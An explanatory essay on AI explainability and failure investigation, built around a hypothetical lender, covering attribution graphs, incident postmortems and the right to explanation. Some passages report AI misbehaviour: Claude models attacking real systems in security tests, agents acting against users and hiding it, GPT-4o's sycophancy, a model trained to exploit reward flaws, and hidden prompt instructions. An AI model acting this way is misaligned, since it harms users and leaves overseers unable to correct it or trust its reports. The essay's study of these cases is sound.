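A hypothetical model has only two neurons, whose activations for a farmer's letter are (3, 4). The autoencoder can use three features: debt, with the pattern (1, 0); farming, with (0, 1); and seasonal income, with (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the activations exactly with either 3 units of debt and 4 of farming, a total of 7, or 5 units of seasonal income. The penalty favours the second description because its total is smaller. That is often sensible, but the autoencoder would do the same even if the model represented debt and farming separately.

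Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million are at most 3% of them.

### Tracing the steps to an answer

Features show which concepts are active but not how they lead to an answer. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features affect each other and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version built with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin".

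1. The researchers first built a replacement model, in which labelled features stand in for most of the original neurons. They left the parts that move information between words as they were.
2. They ran the prompt and recorded the active features. They added error terms to cover the difference between the replacement and the original.
3. They drew an arrow from each feature to the later ones it affected. The size of an arrow is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the weight of the connection, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
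4. They removed whatever contributed little to the answer and grouped similar features by hand.
5. They changed features in the original model to see if it behaved as the graph predicted.

In the finished graph, the "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depended on the intermediate step. *ADAG* (2026) notes that other researchers found a very similar two-step process in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

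The same method showed that a model's explanation of its own arithmetic was wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, and when asked how, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One gave a rough sum of about 92, the other computed the last digit, 5, and the two results combined to give 95.

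How much of a model's behaviour these graphs explain depends on the measure:

- The largest replacement for a small test model predicted the same next word or piece of a word as the original on 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.
- Removing the less important parts of a graph typically cuts its size by a factor of 10 and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The result can still have tens of thousands of arrows.
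- Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

A graph can also predict the right output while misrepresenting how the model computed it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, a transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The usual penalties for using many features encouraged this. The paper also reports preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models, so it is important to test a graph by changing the original model, as the Dallas researchers did.

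These tools may eventually be useful for long prompts, where trying every edit would be slow. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes a test with 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each written to depend on one paragraph. For every question, that paragraph received a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral question. The instructions were contrived, but a lender could use a similar method to find the paragraph that seems to be causing refusals, then delete it and rerun the letters.

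Most lenders can't yet draw attribution graphs for their language models. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, couldn't draw them for its main models, which lacked either public weights or compatible tools. It used three small open models instead, and had to analyse one of those models' responses using a different model as a stand-in.

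### How much inspection can promise

Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI come from not knowing how models work. If a model might be deceptive, its answers are poor evidence of its honesty, so people need to look inside it. Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of faults, and would "bet strongly" on having one within 5 to 10 years. But very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so Amodei wants researchers and governments to speed up the work. Anthropic's goal was to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also says that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from this research, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

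Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in a May 2025 essay that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI. Current methods leave much of a model unexplained, so a search that finds no deception can't prove there is none. He still considered the methods worth having as one safeguard among several.

Karvonen and colleagues later tested whether some of these tools help predict a model's behaviour. They gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour of the model in the conversation. Sometimes the predictor could also use a tool to read that model's activations. None of the three tools they tried, including sparse autoencoders, made the predictions more accurate. This was true for both of the models they studied and for predictors from three companies.

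The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments where researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a model. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, while the cause of a natural one is usually something already in the prompt. One of the tools almost always described both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered.

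I find this result persuasive, partly because the team included people who had helped build two of the three tools. But the experiment didn't cover attribution graphs, and the predictor could only read the activations, not change them. The researchers also had to choose behaviours that prompt changes could explain, since they needed to know the right answers. Internal tools may be more valuable for questions that no prompt change can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized it was being tested.

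Anthropic uses them for questions like this. According to Karvonen and colleagues, in its reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, in June 2026, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic includes evidence from inside the models about whether they recognized tests without saying so, but mostly hedges about how far to trust that evidence. A newer tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, one model describes a set of activations in words and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. A better reconstruction suggests that the description contains more of the information in the activations. But when Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the tool had suggested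 the cause of a behaviour, they found that a language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour.

At least one large bank is also working on ways to monitor AI by inspecting its internal workings. In the October 2026 podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two Barclays analysts discuss their method for doing this. The podcast doesn't show that any bank relies on such monitoring to make loans.

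### Which demands each method can serve

| Method | Most useful for | Can also help with |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Input-output understanding | Accountability, by testing a complaint; data diversity, by comparing results for different groups; failure analysis, by finding what triggers an error |
| Reading stated reasons | Redundancy, by giving a reviewer a chance to spot mistakes | Failure analysis, by suggesting causes to test |
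| Inspecting the model's internal workings | Failure analysis, when prompt changes can't settle the cause | Input-output understanding, by suggesting what to change; redundancy, if an internal warning sign proves reliable |

Stated reasons can help a reviewer even when they are incomplete. For example, they can reveal that the assistant relied on the wrong income. But someone who reads only the reasons will miss the effect of names, so the lender should also keep running paired tests.

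A paired test can show that the assistant treats newcomers' names differently, but it can't show how diverse the training data was, such as how many newcomers' letters it included. If the developer has released the training text, searching it could help with that.

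## When the demand is to know why the system failed

"Why did it go wrong?" can be a question about the past or the future. An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what happened in their case. The head of lending, who has to decide whether to keep the model running, wants to know whether the same thing could happen again and what else might fail. Investigators can often establish the cause of a past failure if the evidence survives. They can't investigate failures that haven't happened, so the best answer for the head of lending is a list of possible failures and a judgement about which ones to guard against.

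### Investigating a rise in refusals

Suppose the lender's refusal rate jumps overnight from 20% to 27%, and nobody notices until the end of the month. The lender has refused 2,700 of 10,000 applications instead of the usual 2,000. An investigation would go in this order:

1. Preserve the records before anyone updates or repairs anything.
2. Reproduce the failure with the same inputs and the same version of the model.
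3. Measure its extent, including which cases it spared.
4. Write down several causes that could explain the pattern.
5. Change one suspected cause at a time and replay the cases.
6. Repair the fault and correct its effects.
7. Add a test that would catch the fault if it came back.

The first step is to preserve the evidence, because repairs can destroy it. In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) proposes the same rule for AI developers in the first six hours, when they may know only that something unusual has happened. The lender saves the applications as the model received them, along with the outputs, the model version, the approval threshold and the original files from the companies that supply its credit records. Rerunning that version on the saved applications reproduces the 2,700 refusals, so the lender can experiment on copies.

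The lender then compares refusals by branch, date and source of data. Only the last comparison shows a difference:

| Source of the credit record | Applications | Usual refusals | Refusals this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1,400 | 280 (20%) | 980 (70%) |
| All other suppliers | 8,600 | 1,720 (20%) | 1,720 (20%) |

All 700 extra refusals involve one supplier, which rules out some causes and suggests others:

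| Possible cause | What it would lead the lender to expect | What the lender finds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updated the model | Changes across all suppliers | The same version all month |
| Someone raised the threshold | More refusals from all suppliers | The same threshold all month |
| This supplier's applicants became riskier | High debts in their bank statements too | Ordinary debts in their bank statements |
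| This supplier's data changed | A sudden jump in one field | Debts 100 times higher than the day before |

The supplier had started sending debts in cents instead of dollars, so a debt of $3,000 arrived as 300,000. A feature-attribution chart would have correctly shown that high debt figures were the main reason the model refused these applicants. Someone who looked only at the chart might have concluded that they had borrowed too much.

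To test the explanation, the lender divides the debts by 100, changes nothing else and runs the 1,400 applications through the model again. Refusals fall from 980 to 280. When it instead multiplies the debts in the previous month's applications from this supplier by 100, the refusal rate rises to about 70%. The cause was therefore outside the model, and retraining the model would have wasted money.

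The lender still needs to compare individual decisions, because totals can hide errors that cancel out. If the correction turned 720 refusals into approvals and 20 approvals into refusals, the total would also fall to 280. The lender would then have 720 applicants to contact and 20 loans to review.

Converting the figures back to dollars repairs this fault, but another supplier could change a different field next month. A more general test is to count refusals by supplier each day. This supplier provides about 67 applications on a working day, and the lender normally refuses about 13 of them. An alert at 24 refusals would rarely go off by chance, and would have gone off on the first day of the fault, when the lender refused about 47 of the supplier's applications. Someone also has to be responsible for responding to the alert. The lender could have noticed the original problem from its total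 refusals on the first day, but nobody was responsible for checking them.

### The evidence in a fatal crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) spent 20 months investigating. The car's records let it reconstruct the final seconds, as described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

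| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognized an emergency and held off braking for one second |
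| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The one-second delay was meant to prevent false alarms and give the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

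Other evidence showed that the operator's statement and the dashcam video were misleading. She said her personal phone was in her purse and she had been using the car's tablet. But the tablet had recorded no interaction near the time of the crash, and a video service's records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In the dashcam video, the pedestrian became visible only about two seconds before impact, which made the crash look hard to avoid. But when police drove the car slowly towards an officer in similar dark clothes, on the same road at night, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

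Two simulations tested what might have prevented the crash. Uber had kept the Volvo's built-in automatic braking switched off while its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which recognized her as a pedestrian and braked in time. These results are less conclusive than the logs, because each company tested its own product and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Uber had also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its simulation which change prevented the crash.

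Investigators who examined only the software would have blamed the discarded positions. The NTSB also examined the company and found that Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, rarely checked videos of them and had no safety division. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as the source of several contributing failures. Putting the operator first is debatable, because the NTSB also called such distraction a typical effect of relying on automation, and Uber had done little to prevent it.

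Some evidence was never collected. Uber's policy required a drug test after a crash, but the supervisor who came to the scene didn't ask the operator to take one. Investigators had to rely on a police specialist, who had examined her and found no grounds for testing.

### Faults that come and go

A language model's failures can be harder to reproduce because its answers vary even when nothing is wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

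The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Engineers traced the first to a routing error and the second to a faulty server setting, and corrected both.

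The third bug was in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. It sometimes made the model leave the most probable next word out of consideration. Whether this happened could depend on which operations ran before or after, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The engineers isolated the bug with a short piece of code that gave wrong results on Google's specialized AI chips and correct results on ordinary processors.

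Anthropic confirmed that the compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It had user complaints consistent with the fault for Opus 3, but couldn't reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4. It reversed the change on all three models, which was a sensible precaution but isn't evidence that the fault affected Sonnet 4.

Anthropic took weeks to find these causes, partly because its tests missed what users were noticing. Claude often recovered from a single mistake, so its test scores hardly changed. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. A company can have good reasons not to keep or open every record, but it then needs another way to reproduce failures, such as asking users to submit examples.

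In 2026, users made similar complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes made in March and April. One was a decision to make the model reason less by default so that it would answer faster. This change was not a malfunction, and Anthropic reversed it after users said they preferred better answers.

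The second change was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public.

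The third was an instruction to keep answers short. Engineers removed lines from the model's standing instructions to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed that this line lowered performance by 3%. Weeks of testing before the release hadn't revealed the drop because the tests covered fewer tasks.

### A cause that nobody has isolated

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it became too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after completing the update.

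OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes, including new training rewards based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from becoming too agreeable.

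This is plausible, since people often like being agreed with, but OpenAI didn't report a test that separated the effects of the changes. Restoring the old version could show that something in the update was responsible, but not which part. To find out, OpenAI could train versions with different combinations of the changes. Testing three changes would require up to eight versions, because a change that is harmless alone may matter when combined with another.

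Fortune (2025) reported a rival explanation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden instructions before and after the reversal, and to have found differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed those instructions on the Sunday night to reduce the problem, so the two versions would have differed whatever the original cause was.

OpenAI could say more about why it released the update. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because other test results were good and trial users liked it. Its release process had no test for excessive agreeableness. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, which could prevent similar failures even if nobody finds the exact cause of this one.

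### Accepting the model's own story

A language model can write a convincing explanation of its own failure, so investigators may be tempted to skip the replay. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Because the models' written reasoning kept describing their surroundings as a simulation, Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake.

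Anthropic later replayed parts of the incidents with edited evidence. At one point in the most serious case, clues that the system was real increased how often the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% of replays to 88%, but didn't make it less likely to continue. The model dropped its original plan only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task, and that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

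The replays have limits too. They couldn't perfectly recreate the original conditions, and they don't explain how the model came to reason this way. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models but found no single root cause.

The known extent of the problem also changed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which was in a set the search hadn't included. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

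Investigators can also be too quick to suspect bad intentions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action isn't enough to show that a model has harmful goals, and notes that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Replays can help with both kinds of mistake, because investigators can change something that should matter under one explanation and see whether the model behaves differently.

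### Whether explanation tools help find faults

Explanation tools can help investigators suggest possible causes. If the lender had compared attributions from before and after the rise in refusals, the sudden importance of debt would have been a good clue. But Sheh and Monteath warn that a post-hoc explanation can fit a system's behaviour yet have little to do with the underlying fault. Experiments with planted faults show how much this limitation matters.

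In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to depend on irrelevant signals, such as a tag, a stripe or a background blur. They tested three kinds of explanation: attributions, measures of how much the model used a chosen concept, and rankings of influential training examples. The methods were ineffective when the person using them didn't know which signal to look for, especially with blur, which is hard to see as a separate object. Attributions also sometimes made a model appear to depend on an irrelevant signal when it didn't.

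Knowing the signal makes the task much easier. Someone who suspects that a tag affects the output can add one to an image and see whether the output changes, but people investigating a new failure usually have no such suspicion to test.

In an earlier study by Adebayo and others, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants saw attributions alongside a model's predictions. They failed to use the attributions to identify defective models, and relied mainly on whether the predictions looked right.

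A readable model can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for. Weld and Bansal, in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Its graph showed that asthma lowered the risk, which would surprise doctors. The researchers concluded that the asthma patients in the data had done well because they typically received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model was highly accurate on test data with the same pattern, but it could have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who hadn't received such care.

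An expert could correct this by removing asthma's effect from the model or by adding information about previous treatment. Adding the information seems better because it was missing from the data. However, doctors couldn't read a model with millions of pixels as inputs the way they could read this one, which had a moderate number of meaningful inputs.

For a language model, the most informative test may be Anthropic's blind auditing experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. The model learned about these flaws from invented documents. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

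Four teams, who didn't know the aim, then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to make the model reveal the aim. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, didn't find the aim.

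This suggests that access matters a great deal, though one team's failure could also reflect its members or its choice of methods. The task was also easier than many real investigations, because the researchers had planted a single aim and left documents about it in the training data. There may be no such documents for an ordinary fault. A lender that can only send applications to its developer's model shouldn't expect to find every cause by itself.

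### Looking for the next failure

Engineers had methods for anticipating failures long before modern AI. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part and asks how each could fail and what would follow. In a common version, a team rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the ratings:

priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

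The lender might rate a supplier's change of units 7 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to a priority of 224. A daily count of refusals by supplier might reduce the difficulty of detection to 2 and the priority to 56. A total outage, rated 5, 5 and 1, would have a priority of only 25 because everybody would notice it at once.

These numbers help people decide what to discuss first, but they aren't measurements. A catastrophic failure rated 10, 3 and 3 has the same priority as a minor one rated 3, 6 and 5. FMEA can also miss failures in which every part works as designed. The lender's model, its software and the supplier's new file could each have passed its own tests.

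System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) was designed for such cases by Nancy Leveson, who also worked on the experiment with 27 versions of a missile program. It treats safety as a problem of control, and includes people and organizations as well as machines. As set out in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), analysts:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
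2. Draw who or what controls each process, and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe: if someone fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or continues too long.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

One loss for the lender is refusing people who would repay. The operations manager can prevent some of these refusals by suspending automatic decisions, so leaving them running when the data is wrong would be an unsafe action. The manager could easily make this mistake if nobody reports refusals broken down by supplier. Asking the same questions about the Uber car would have drawn attention to the operator, who was supposed to brake in an emergency but got no alert when the system recognized one.

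The analysis takes time, depends on what people can imagine, and doesn't give the probability of a failure. An alternative is to search test results for groups of cases with unusually high error rates. For tabular data, a program can try many combinations of attributes, such as self-employed applicants at rural branches. For images, it can group pictures that the model represents similarly and look for groups with many mistakes.

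These searches find only some of the groups a model handles badly. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested their method in 1,235 settings where they already knew the group, and it identified the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

A search can also find groups that aren't real weak spots. If the lender tested the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes at the 95% level, it could expect about 51 to look unusual by chance. It should search one half of its past loans and check any suspicious group in the other half. This would still miss groups of reliable people whom the lender wrongly refuses.

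### What companies have to record and report

Investigators need more detailed records for an AI agent, which takes actions as well as producing text, than for a credit model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the causes of incidents into three types: the system itself, such as dangerous training data; its context, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page; and its reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, system documentation and access, and information about the tools it used. If the lender's assistant approved a loan after reading a letter with hidden instructions, a log of the approval alone wouldn't show why the assistant approved it.

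The law is more specific about reporting incidents than about investigating them. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for the most widespread or disruptive cases. It isn't clear whether this duty, like the right to explanation in Article 86, has any effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

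The lender's 700 wrong refusals probably wouldn't qualify as a serious incident unless they broke a law on fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination. The lender's own regulator might still expect to hear about them.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. But according to AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, the article and its draft guidance cover what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to investigate. The same review finds that the reporting framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, has 29 criteria for describing an incident but no method for establishing the facts.

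Separate rules cover developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. In the EU, they must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. US regulators have required companies to report certain self-driving car crashes since 2021, three years after the death in Tempe.

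These rules mostly leave the investigation to the company whose system failed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they tried to hide what they had done.

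Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four security incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The lender could ask for similar access in its contract with the developer, so that an outside investigator could replay a failure without relying on the developer's account.

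## When the person wants reasons for their own sake

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant and then deals with all five demands. A named manager reviews the refusal and can overturn it. A second system gives the same result as the first, and the training data included many similar borrowers. The lender tells the applicant which changes would lead to approval, and an investigation finds no fault. The applicant has decided not to borrow, but still asks, "Why did you refuse me?"

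The answer wouldn't change any decision. Philosophers disagree about whether the lender still owes this person something. Their debate over a right to explanation is largely about how much of that right remains once an institution has met people's other needs.

### The case that little is left

*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) argues that people value interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, and that concentrating on it makes them overlook other ways to achieve those ends. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) summarizes how Krishnan would pursue two of these ends directly. To find discrimination, people can compare outcomes across groups, and developers have ways to correct a biased model without explaining it. To justify relying on a system, people need only show that it is reliable.

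Separating the five demands follows the same approach and gives the applicant much of what they might want. If they suspect that the lender refuses too many newcomers, refusal rates are better evidence than an account of one decision. But an applicant can accept that the lender treats newcomers fairly overall and still think it misjudged their own application. Pedeferri (2021) notes in a summary of Krishnan's paper that Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

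Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to a general requirement to explain AI systems. We don't expect people to explain every decision they make, only those that call for an explanation because of the harm they could do. Refusing a loan is one of Robbins's examples. The argument helps the applicant more than the lender, because Robbins concludes that opaque machine learning shouldn't make this decision at all, and that if the lender wants to automate it, people should write the rules by hand.

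Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, for example that income may count and skin colour may not. Robbins's "catch" is that anyone who knows this could program the rules directly, without machine learning. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that people can agree on the considerations without knowing how much weight each should have. A law school might decide to look only at grades and test scores, and still need data to find the best combination. The lender is in the same position with income and debt. Robbins's choice is between opaque models and handwritten rules, but the lender could also use machine learning to set the weights in a readable points score.

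The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque systems by comparing them to medical treatments, which doctors have often used without knowing how they work. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol. Researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. London argued in 2019 that where we lack causal knowledge, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can harm patients through missed diseases or unnecessary tests. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people generally adopt reliabilism towards machine learning without saying so. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

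The comparison with medicine works less well for the applicant. A drug trial can follow patients who don't receive the drug, but the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Doctors and patients usually want the same result, while the lender and the applicant have competing interests. A patient can also decline a treatment, but an applicant can't decline a refusal. London's point about accuracy still matters, though. If using an explainable model meant refusing an extra 50 reliable applicants each month, those people would lose loans so that everyone else could have explanations.

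### The case that people need explanations

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 for a right to explanation based on informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests. As Buijsman describes the argument, people need explanations to plan how to reach their goals under a system of rules and to hold others accountable for mistakes or unfairness.

Input-output understanding already meets much of the need to plan, and accountability meets the need to have mistakes corrected. To see what else Vredenburgh's argument supports, imagine that the lender's auditors silently correct every mistake within an hour, and that its refusal letters give exact next steps, such as "Pay $3,000 off your credit card and reapply in May."

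Nobody loses a loan through an error, and everyone can follow the instructions in their letter. But applicants can't object that the underlying rule is unfair, or work out whether changing jobs next year would affect their chances. On Vredenburgh's view, it matters that people can steer these outcomes themselves, even if the outcomes would be the same. That is a reason for the lender to publish its general rules before people apply, since a letter that arrives after a refusal is too late for some plans.

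A less demanding alternative is to publish the system's purpose, error rates and known biases without explaining the model. Buijsman thinks this would help people object to the system as a whole, but it wouldn't show an applicant what was wrong with a particular refusal.

Buijsman's own argument is aimed at people who, like London, care most about outcomes. An accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people have to use it. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another experiment, with 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

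Explanations also help people correct mistakes later. An applicant might accept every fact in the lender's record but think that payments missed during a hospital stay shouldn't count against them. They can't make that argument unless they know the missed payments mattered.

The weakest part of Buijsman's case is the evidence that explanations improve decisions. Buijsman accepts that feature scores and counterfactuals made little or no difference in most experiments, but replies that they didn't help people understand the systems either, so the experiments can't show what real understanding would do. This may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any explanation that fails can be dismissed as not a real one. Buijsman does cite a few studies in which explanations designed to make answers easier to check reduced overreliance. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system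 leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against it.

So Buijsman would keep opaque models away from decisions that people need to explain, rather than ban them altogether. One health insurer automatically pays claims that its system scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who decide without help from AI. This means every rejection comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

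The lender could do the same by letting its model approve about 8,000 applications a month and giving the other 2,000 to employees. Each employee can read 420 files a month, so the lender would need five employees instead of two. This seems the most practical response to the dispute, but employees would know that the model hadn't approved these applicants, so they might lean towards refusal. They might also be worse than the model at predicting who will repay. The lender could mix in some files that the model would have approved and see how many the employees refuse.

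### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation of a decision describes what produced it, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the decision was right. Babic and colleagues base this on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. Suppose a man donates blood because the service will test it for a disease he thinks he has. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting patients at risk.

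Now take an applicant whose estimated probability of repayment is 78%, below the lender's threshold of 85%. An explanation might show that missed payments lowered the estimate, but it wouldn't show that 85% is a reasonable threshold. Suppose the lender earns $1,500 on a typical loan if the borrower repays and loses $8,500 if they don't. With a probability of repayment *p*, its expected profit in dollars is:

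1,500*p* − 8,500(1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* is 0.85. At 0.78, the lender would expect to lose $700. The lender can give that expected loss as a justification for the refusal without looking inside the model. The applicant can dispute it, for instance by asking whether the estimate is accurate for people like them or whether the lender could charge a higher rate instead.

Babic and colleagues argue that people need a right to justification rather than explanation, including for loan decisions. They compare it to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without investigating what really moved the judge. Having to justify decisions gives others something to scrutinize and makes decision-makers stop and think. It also shows respect for the person affected, even if nothing will change. This best explains what the applicant who no longer wants a loan is still asking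 for. But Babic and colleagues warn that a justification could also be an "opiate for the masses" that placates people and suppresses criticism.

A more serious difficulty is that a decision can have a good justification and a bad cause. Suppose the model refused an applicant mainly because of their postcode, which reveals their likely ethnic origin. The lender then writes, truthfully, that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. Those debts might justify a refusal, but the letter omits the main reason for this one. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe, and the applicant has a similar reason to care about the postcode. US law already requires refusal notices to give the factors that the lender actually used.

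Babic and colleagues could reply that post-hoc explanations don't reveal the real cause either. At a 2022 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic compared such explanations to a court clerk saying that a judge denied parole because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. The criticism is fair for some methods, but the lender can rerun the application with another postcode and see whether the decision changes. Applicants therefore need both a justification and some assurance about what caused the decision.

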